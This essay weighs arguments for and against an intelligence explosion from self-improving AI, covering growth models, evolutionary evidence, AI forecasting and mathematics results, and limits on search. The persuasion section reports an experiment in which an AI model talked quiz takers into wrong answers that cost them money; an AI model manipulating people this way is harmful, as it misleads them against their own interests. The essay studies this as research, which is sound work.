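If every round takes at least a month, only 12 rounds can finish in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains are. Ord's theorem says that capability reaches infinity by a particular date if and only if two conditions hold:

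1. **The generation times add up to a finite total.** Infinitely many rounds can then finish before the date. This works if each round takes half as long as the last, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. It doesn't work if the nth round takes 1/n of a year, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit.
2. **The gains add up to an infinite total.** Infinitely many rounds can then carry capability past every level.

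Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord shows this by comparing two systems. One multiplies its capability by 2^A in every round, but its generation time falls only as 1/n, so it never reaches infinite capability in a finite time. The other adds only 1/n to its capability in the nth round, but its generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, so it does reach infinite capability in a finite time.

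Even the most extreme form of growth is therefore possible with diminishing gains. The earlier system with gains of 50/n needed about 37 million rounds to reach a capability of 1,000. If its first round took a day and each later round took half as long as the last, it would finish all 37 million within two days. Chalmers's halving series would still stop 21 per cent above its starting point, however fast the rounds went, because its gains add up to a finite total.

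No real system could keep halving its generation time like this. The hundredth round would have to take about 10⁻²⁵ seconds, less time than light needs to cross a proton. Ord expects every kind of feedback to have some minimum generation time. An AI agent might redesign its scaffold in seconds, though that kind of improvement would soon run out. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

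In the scenario Ord considers most plausible, progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shorten and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and then levels off as the system approaches some ceiling.

This only modestly supports the sceptical case. In the example with r = 1.2, the 14th doubling would take slightly less than a month. If no round could take less than a month, the continuous formula would stop being realistic around month 39, but efficiency would already have risen about 8,000-fold. Ord also notes that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

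### Why today's growth can't settle the outcome

Both of Ord's conditions depend on the whole series of improvements, so measuring a few rounds can't show whether they hold. Strong returns may later collapse, and weak ones may recover after somebody invents a new method. Ord still counts a measured growth exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests tracking how the exponent changes and how far generation times can fall.

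Even if r never changed, it would be hard to tell which side of the threshold a system was on. Suppose again that β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months. The first two doublings take 12.2 months in total at r = 0.95 and 11.8 months at r = 1.05, a difference of about 12 days. Measurements of AI capability are much too noisy to detect that difference, even though the formula reaches infinity in just under 15 years at r = 1.05 and never does at r = 0.95.

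Thorstad gives a historical example of how projections like this go wrong. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time it grew exponentially or faster. A well-known model published in 1960 fitted the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

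### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and that this will cause a fundamental break in human history. For the sake of argument, he accepts that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach human level, but he disputes the hypothesis's assumptions about growth.

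Thorstad considers the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before we look at the evidence and needs strong evidence to become credible. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for the hypothesis. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20. In a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that showing such growth is possible isn't enough to show that it's likely.

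Roodman (2026) fitted a model to the long-run history of world economic output and found that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. In the fitted model, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. This weakens the general presumption against acceleration, but the model describes economic output, not machine intelligence, and it relies on the same kind of extrapolation as the 1960 population forecast.

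Thorstad's second reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about every two years, but the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same trend, since the difficulty comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them. Even a small rise in difficulty would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

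However, the supply of research can compound too. An 18-fold rise in research over about 21 doublings means each doubling needed roughly 14 per cent more than the one before. If each doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the number of researchers, their number would have grown far faster than the difficulty. That doesn't happen with human researchers, but it could with AI researchers that run on the chips. The calculation leaves out factories and experiments, which might not keep up, but it shows that the semiconductor record is poor evidence that rising difficulty alone would stop a self-improving AI.

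The same record is central to Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who defined the rate of progress as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In support, he supposed that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly replied that effort had grown enormously, but his conclusion that recalcitrance had risen depends on the unit of measurement. The research needed to double a chip's capacity rose 18-fold, but each doubling added far more transistors than the last, so the research needed per additional transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Thorstad's criticism works only if intelligence grows much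 more slowly than hardware capacity.

Thorstad argues for this separately. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites Thompson and colleagues' results on chess and weather forecasting, but whether those show diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure performance, as with Elo ratings. His two remaining reasons are bottlenecks and physical constraints. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated and the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Heat, energy, money and the size of atoms also limit chips. These are reasons to expect r to fall as AI improves, or to expect a ceiling, but they don't show how far above human level either would happen.

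Jaime Sevilla raised the main objection in May 2024, in comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper. Sevilla argued that standard growth models predict faster-than-exponential growth even when ideas get much harder to find, if AI can do most economically useful work and economic output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can overcome them by assuming correspondingly stronger growth. He had offered them as one of five reasons for doubt that a good argument for the hypothesis would have to outweigh. He also said that his paper was about machine intelligence, not the economy. Harris agreed that automating most human work wouldn't by itself make AI intelligent enough to overpower people.

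Thorstad's reply is fair, but it limits what his case can establish. Rising difficulty is a reason to ask for evidence about how fast the supply of research would grow, but it doesn't by itself make an explosion unlikely. *Rebooting the singularity* takes advantage of this by defending a weaker hypothesis, that technology will advance rapidly once AI can contribute to AI research. The paper treats this hypothesis as nearly as worrying for safety as the strong version, and much easier to support.

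People also disagree about how long acceleration would have to last. In a discussion of Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper, one commenter argued that a few days might be enough if they took AI past human level, because people would then no longer control their own future. Thorstad replied that brief acceleration leads to something like the population growth of the past two centuries, which was impressive but hardly a complete break with history. The answer depends on how much happens before the acceleration ends. Even if it lasted for only ten doublings, AI efficiency would rise about a thousandfold, so the same chips could run a thousand times as many AI researchers, though not necessarily more intelligent ones.

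## How much room there is above human level

Even a thousand times as many AI researchers would achieve little if useful discoveries soon became too hard to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, called this outcome an "intelligence fizzle" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In this scenario, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w) units. If w is a million and the logarithm is to base 10, the AI gains 6 units, and adding those to its work raises the next gain only to 6.000003. People could still build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people.

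Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion and described the fizzle for comparison. The fizzle is an extreme version of Kruel's first premise, that returns to intelligence diminish soon above human level. If that premise is true, AI systems that match the best human experts should gain little from becoming more intelligent.

### What exceptional people achieve

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is "situational", meaning that a mind can do only what its body, surroundings and culture allow. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week, children who grow up without human contact never learn to speak, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago had little knowledge or technology to build on. Chollet also argued that if the brain were the deciding factor, people with exceptionally high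 IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, which they don't. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today.

Yudkowsky answered the essay line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). They disagree partly about the "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet cited as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three coin flips. Two of them begin with two heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If all eight are equally likely, seeing two heads doesn't help us predict the third flip.

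Yudkowsky replied that the real world is much more regular than this. A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts from the assumption that a coin might have any bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next flip is heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two-thirds. The rule adjusts to whatever bias the coin has, and does only slightly worse than guessing 50-50 if the coin is fair. A person can do better by noticing that a sequence alternates between heads and tails, a pattern the rule can't detect. One reasoner can therefore be more general than another in the kinds of world that actually exist, and the theorem doesn't establish how far above people that ordering continues.

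Yudkowsky pointed out that von Neumann's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than anyone else's, and was unlikely to contain any complex new machinery. If an ability needs ten genes, and half the population has each of them, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the separate genes, so complicated abilities are either nearly universal in a species or absent. People differ by small variations on one design. The most exceptional people therefore don't show the limit of intelligence, just as the cleverest chimpanzees' inability to build rockets didn't show that no primate would walk on the Moon.

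This reply refutes Chollet's inference from IQ to a general limit, because the achievements of gifted people are evidence only about small increases in intelligence with speed, memory, lifespan and the number of copies held fixed. A machine could change all four.

Chollet's point about surroundings holds up better. Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs some experience of the world, and objected only that nobody had shown it needs a lot. He also imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, and supposed that progress might then be only 50 times as fast. By that guess, 95 per cent of the extra speed would be wasted. Progress would still be extremely fast, but the researchers would lose the extra speed to waiting, so the example supports Kruel's premise about resources more than the one about returns.

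### The evolutionary evidence

Another sceptical argument, known as "hard intelligence", begins with natural selection. People dominate other species because of their intelligence, so selection should have kept increasing it for as long as that was worthwhile. If the increase stopped, the returns to further intelligence had presumably collapsed at about the current human level.

However, natural selection only tested better brains in the body of an ape. The human brain already uses 15 to 20 per cent of the body's energy, and a bigger head makes birth more dangerous. A clever individual also bears all the burdens of a bigger brain while the rest of the group copies its inventions, so selection can stop well short of the intelligence that would benefit everyone. And people may have had language for only 50,000 to 150,000 years, which would have given evolution little time to reorganise the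 brain around it. Computers don't face these particular limits, though they have others.

Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. If each improvement in the brain were exponentially harder than the one before, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But *Homo erectus* didn't take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* took to become *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky rightly called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Time is a poor measure of how much selection took place, and we have no scale that can show the two changes in intelligence were equally large.

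A second inference uses brain size. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy, so selection enlarges the brain only until the benefit of a little more tissue equals the burden of growing and fueling it. Over the last few million years, our ancestors' brains grew larger and larger. Yudkowsky concluded that the benefit of extra tissue had been rising, probably because the brain's "software" was improving and made better use of it. Returns to size may still have diminished within any one design, with each better design raising the size at which further growth stopped being worthwhile. The inference also assumes that the burden of extra tissue stayed about the same. If cooking or hunting made energy easier to get, brains could have grown without extra tissue becoming more useful.

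The evolutionary evidence is also subject to a selection effect, which Yudkowsky discusses in his report as "anthropic bias". Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, because almost every lineage gets stuck. Anyone who asks how hard the steps were must live on one of those planets and will see an unbroken run of successful steps in their own ancestry, so they can't infer from the fossil record that the steps were easy.

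Suppose that several extremely unlikely steps had to occur, one after another, for intelligence to evolve before a planet became uninhabitable. On the rare planets where all of them occurred, the average gap between steps equals the available time divided by one more than the number of steps. With five steps and five billion years, that's about 800 million years. One such step could easily have occurred right at the end, during the few million years of human evolution, but two would be very surprising. So luck probably doesn't explain the whole series of improvements from *Australopithecus* onwards.

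The selection effect is a bigger problem for extrapolating beyond human level. Every step up to human level had to succeed for people to exist and study the question, but their existence doesn't depend on any step above that level succeeding. The fossil record would look the same whether returns to intelligence continued past human level or collapsed there.

It would still be strange for a general ceiling on intelligence to be at human level. Farming led to computers in roughly 10,000 years, which is too short a time for evolution to change much. A species therefore starts building technology soon after it becomes intelligent enough, before evolution can make it much more intelligent. We should expect the first species that builds computers on a planet to have close to the minimum intelligence needed, and there is no particular reason for that minimum to be near the maximum possible. Biology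 also imposes limits that don't apply to machines, such as slow signals. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at little more than 100 metres a second, while signals in electronic circuits travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

A system that learns mainly by imitating human writing might level off near the ability of the best writers, because its data contain nothing better. For such a system, a plateau near human level would not be a coincidence. It would be one of the less permanent ceilings on Ord's list, and we can look for it by watching what happens when AI catches up with human experts.

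### Forecasting

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't get far past people in many fields. They accepted that machines easily beat people at chess, where speed matters, but thought few real tasks are like this. They argued that people are already close to the limit in many other tasks, because most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves and can't be removed. Specifically, they predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

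Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely, although AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes them as believing that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". They doubt only how much the increase will achieve.

Irreducible error is easy to see in the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If an event really has a 70 per cent chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70 per cent, with an expected score of

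0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening and a forecaster puts it at 60 per cent. The forecast's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.22. Correcting the forecast to 70 per cent lowers the expected score to 0.21, and no amount of intelligence can lower it further. The same correction is substantial when measured in profit. If a prediction market charges 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, someone who knows the true probability can buy it and make an average profit of 17 per cent.

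The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points, about one year of AI progress at the time, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. AI seems to have caught up sooner. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction platforms.

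The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, objected to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute concedes that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and plans to collect new human forecasts.

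The summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI answered the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which means two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94 per cent of the time. The gap was much larger in earlier seasons.

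| Season | Bots' score against the professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

As individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a different Metaculus competition, open to the public, a bot was in first place in August and AI held five of the top ten positions. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

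*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "now-falsified" is premature, because bots have caught up with trained people but haven't clearly passed them. If people are near the limit, the bots' score against them should stay around zero, but if there is room above human level, it should become clearly positive within a few seasons. The jump between 2025 and 2026 doesn't favour either possibility, because we would expect AI to catch up in both cases.

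Comparisons with market prices give a better idea of how much room is left. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 forecasters and found that 442 did worse than the price they had seen. After a correction for testing that many forecasters, none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but anyone could have matched the price by copying it, so coming close is weak evidence of skill.

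*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, in a harder test on prediction markets, an AI system did worse than the market consensus, but a combination of the two did better than the consensus alone. No combination could have improved on the market if it had already reached the limit of predictability, so at least some of the remaining error is reducible, though this doesn't tell us how much.

### Persuasion

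The evidence on persuasion is a less direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because persuading people to agree is much easier than persuading them to harm themselves. They criticised a well-known set of tests of dangerous AI abilities on these grounds. In some, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and in others the most they could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

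An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), comes somewhat closer. About 1,200 Americans took an online quiz and could earn money for correct answers. Some discussed the questions with another person and some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The persuaders argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, and the human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the AI's suggested answer about 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the human persuaders. When the AI argued for wrong answers, quiz takers scored lower and earned less.

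So even an old model could talk people into choices that cost them money, and did it better than people who had an incentive to persuade. However, the quiz takers lost small sums without knowing it, by trusting bad factual information. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or fraudsters. The experiment shows that there is room above the average person's level of persuasion, but not whether there is much room above the best human persuaders, or whether any argument could make people knowingly give up something they value.

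### Mathematics

AI has gone well beyond matching experts in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given value can stray from a simple estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a version of its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result on a related problem in the process. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before.

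On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalised form of it. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent programs had accepted every step. All 175,187 files also passed a separate check by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

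Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that, on the same day as the proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

Mathematics hasn't followed the pattern of Yudkowsky's fizzle, in which a reconstructed von Neumann does less interesting work than the original because people have already made the easy discoveries. Generations of excellent mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, yet a proof was still there to be found, and it seems to have needed no new information about the world. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), a round-up of reactions, cites one number theorist's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.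 If so, the ingredients were largely available, and mathematicians had lacked the ability to put them together. That is a direct counterexample to the idea that surroundings always limit achievement more than intelligence does.

It is less clear how much credit the machine deserves. Alpöge spent months guiding the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI, and they could count this as the achievement of a person with a very good tool. That description fits less well with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, because, as Torres notes, most of those came from a single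 prompt.

Even a spectacular proof shows only that something valuable lay beyond what people had managed, not how much more intelligence the next discovery will need. The written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. If each further problem of that importance needs ten times as much work as the last, mathematics could have enormous room above human level and still have severely diminishing returns. The change between August and November can't settle this either, because the amount of expert guidance may have changed along with the model.

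There are also good reasons why mathematics might have more room than most fields. A program can check a proof, so an AI can try huge numbers of ideas and discard the bad ones without waiting for anybody. The answer doesn't depend on chance or on facts nobody has collected. An election forecaster has none of these advantages and gets at most a few results a year to learn from.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

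In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested thinking about these differences by asking what the marginal return to intelligence is in each field. Economists use "marginal return" to mean the extra output a business gets from adding one more worker or machine and changing nothing else. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from another pilot, and a field may likewise gain little from more intelligence until it gets more of something else.

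Amodei listed five things that can limit how much intelligence helps: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, restrictions that people impose, and the laws of physics. In pure mathematics the first four hardly matter, so extra intelligence can help a lot. In forecasting, missing data and unpredictability both matter, and another source of information might help more than a cleverer forecaster. When someone tries to persuade a cautious person, that person's own interests are a limit, and a better argument may not change them.

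These limits can change. Amodei expected other factors to hold intelligence back at first, and then expected it to find ways around many of them, though never around the laws of physics. For example, it could design experiments that need less time or data. He was optimistic about biology, arguing that a small number of researchers make a disproportionate share of important discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Chollet drew the opposite conclusion from evidence about exceptional people, and the two arguments have a similar weakness. A scientist who has made one great discovery gets more money, better colleagues and a larger laboratory, so later discoveries aren't due to talent alone.

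Recursive self-improvement depends most on the returns to intelligence in AI research. Parts of that research resemble mathematics because results can be checked quickly. A program can test whether a new piece of code gives the same output as the old one and runs faster, so an AI can try thousands of versions. It is harder to tell whether a new training method produces a more capable system at a large scale, because somebody usually has to train the system to find out.

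## What no searcher can do, however intelligent

A program that tests thousands of versions of a piece of code still misses almost all the possible versions. The set of all candidate solutions to a problem is called the search space, and it is usually far too large to search completely. Kruel's premise that better designs depend on more than intelligence rests partly on the size of this space. Some limits on search are theorems or laws of physics, while others are guesses that nobody has disproved.

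### How search spaces grow

A design with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ versions. Ten choices give about a thousand versions, 20 give about a million, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Extra speed therefore helps very little with exhaustive search. Suppose that in one day a computer can try every version of a design with 50 yes-or-no choices. A computer a million times as fast can handle only 70 choices in a day, because a million is about 2²⁰. Another millionfold speed-up raises the number to 90.

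An AI model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, a number with about three trillion digits. Developers can still train very large models in months, because training algorithms estimate which small change to each parameter would reduce the model's errors and then adjust all the parameters together, instead of trying the settings one by one.

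A combination lock shows how much this kind of feedback can shorten a search. A lock with 20 dials and ten digits on each has 10²⁰ combinations. If the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, a machine that tries a billion combinations a second needs about 3,000 years to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 200 tries are enough. A clever searcher can notice clicks that others miss, but has no such advantage on a lock that doesn't click.

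### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

The no-free-lunch theorem that Chollet cited has a version for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It applies to the following situation:

- There is a finite set of candidates, and a function f gives each candidate one of finitely many scores.
- A search algorithm picks each new candidate using only the candidates it has already tried and their scores. It never tries the same one twice.
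- After m tries, the algorithm has seen a sequence of scores, d.

For any two algorithms a and b, any m and any sequence d, the theorem states that

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every possible function f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that moves towards higher scores finds the best candidate no sooner, on average, than one that moves towards lower scores.

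Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that the real world is much more regular than the theorem assumes, and this holds for search too. Almost all possible functions have no pattern. If there are a million candidates and each scores 0 or 1, listing all the scores takes a million bits. Fewer than one in 10²⁹ of these functions has a description at least 100 bits shorter. Engineering problems belong to this tiny minority. For example, making one beam of a bridge a millimetre thicker changes its strength only slightly, so testing one design helps predict how similar designs will perform.

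Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that the theorem holds for a smaller set of problems exactly when the set contains every shuffled version of each problem in it. A shuffled version of chip design would randomly swap speeds among the layouts, and no engineer faces that problem. The theorem does show that no searcher can improve at everything, since it can do better on some problems only by making assumptions that are wrong for others. But a self-improving AI only has to get better at the problems that actually arise.

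### Problems that are easy to check and hard to solve

Even a problem with plenty of structure can be hard. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check.

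A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give us one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has such a method. As of late November 2026, nobody had published a proof either way.

A commenter on Kruel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argued that a self-improving AI's efforts to design better hardware and software might quickly reach diminishing returns, because both involve NP-hard problems. Designing circuits involves versions of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Managing memory involves graph colouring, because two values that a program needs at the same time can't share a storage slot, just as neighbouring countries on a map can't share a colour.

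The same commenter pointed out several weaknesses in the argument. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the cases engineers meet may be much more regular. In 2006, a team led by the mathematician David Applegate found the shortest route through 85,900 points in a real chip-design problem, where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Compiler researchers have also found that the colouring problem becomes easy if a program is first rewritten so that each variable receives a value only once, although related parts of memory management remain hard.

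The size of the problem matters too. At n = 100, an exponential method that takes 1.1ⁿ steps needs only about 14,000, while a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10²⁰. Basu and Sabin note that, for the same reason, a proof that P equals NP might not lead to a method fast enough to use.

Engineers can also settle for a good design instead of the best one, but some approximations are NP-hard too. The vertex-cover problem is to choose the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point at one or both ends. A simple method that repeatedly picks an uncovered link and chooses both its ends never uses more than twice the minimum number of points. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI released in October, includes a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. If P and NP differ, no amount of intelligence will produce a fast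 method with such a guarantee. A method could still do much better than its guarantee on ordinary networks.

The best reply came from another commenter, who asked why an AI would need to solve such hard problems at all when it could improve itself by solving many easier ones. Each new design only has to be better than the last, and people have improved chips and software for decades without finding the best possible layouts. NP-hardness applies to human engineers as much as to machines, and it doesn't show that the engineers are already near the limit.

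A proposed limit can also be disproved without any practical effect. The satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, is to decide whether any combination of settings for a list of switches (the variables) satisfies a list of rules (the clauses). The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of switches, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The next day, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, more than any computer could store.

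After AI refuted this supposed limit on computation, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson went from 97 to 95 per cent confident that P and NP differ. In November, within a month of the refutation, Anthropic and OpenAI used AI to prove a related conjecture, that calculating the "permanent" of an n × n grid of numbers takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, then raised his confidence to 96 per cent.

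### Ideal searchers and what they cost

Theorists have described searchers that are optimal in a precise sense. In 1973, Leonid Levin proposed a procedure for any problem whose solutions a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of length ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the running time, until one of them produces a correct solution. If some program of length ℓ would produce and check a solution in t steps, Levin search needs at most about

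2^ℓ × t steps

The factor 2^ℓ doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, but in practice that constant is enormous. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long, yet 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. If P equals NP, Levin search already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever they exist, but it would take far too long to be useful.

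AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an ideal agent that also has to learn what kind of world it is in. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged across these programs. No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce an output. Hutter also described a version limited to programs of at most ℓ bits and t steps per decision. Each decision then takes on the order of 2^ℓ × t steps, which, as with Levin search, grows exponentially with program length.

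Kruel objected to citing AIXI as evidence that a simple algorithm could reach superhuman intelligence. Kruel argued that AIXI is as far from practical intelligence as a theoretical computer with infinite memory is from a supercomputer. The comparison is fair, and AIXI also doesn't improve itself, since it is defined as optimal from the start.

By the same formula, each bit of the solution that a practical searcher already knows halves the work. If it can work out 980 bits of a 1,000-bit program in advance, only 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities remain. Knowing 40 bits helps as much as the million-million-fold speed-up that let exhaustive search handle 40 extra choices.

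### The Fourier transform

The commenter who raised NP-hardness also thought some everyday algorithms might already be close to the best possible. The fast Fourier transform looked like one of them for 60 years.

The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present:

Xₖ = Σ xⱼ × e^(−2πijk/n)

MRI scanners, mobile phones and audio software all use it. Each of the n results is a sum of n terms, so the direct method takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into those in even and odd positions and transforms each half separately. It then combines the two halves in about n further operations. If T(n) is the total, then

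T(n) = 2 × T(n/2) + n

The method splits each half again until only single samples remain. That takes log₂ n rounds, with about n operations in each, so the total is about n log n.

The table compares the methods for 1,048,576 samples, which is 2²⁰. It leaves out constant factors, which can be large.

| Method or limit | Growth | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | n² | 1.1 trillion |
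| Fast Fourier transform | n log n | 21 million |
| Floor proved in November 2026 | n √(log n) | 4.7 million |
| One operation per sample | n | 1 million |

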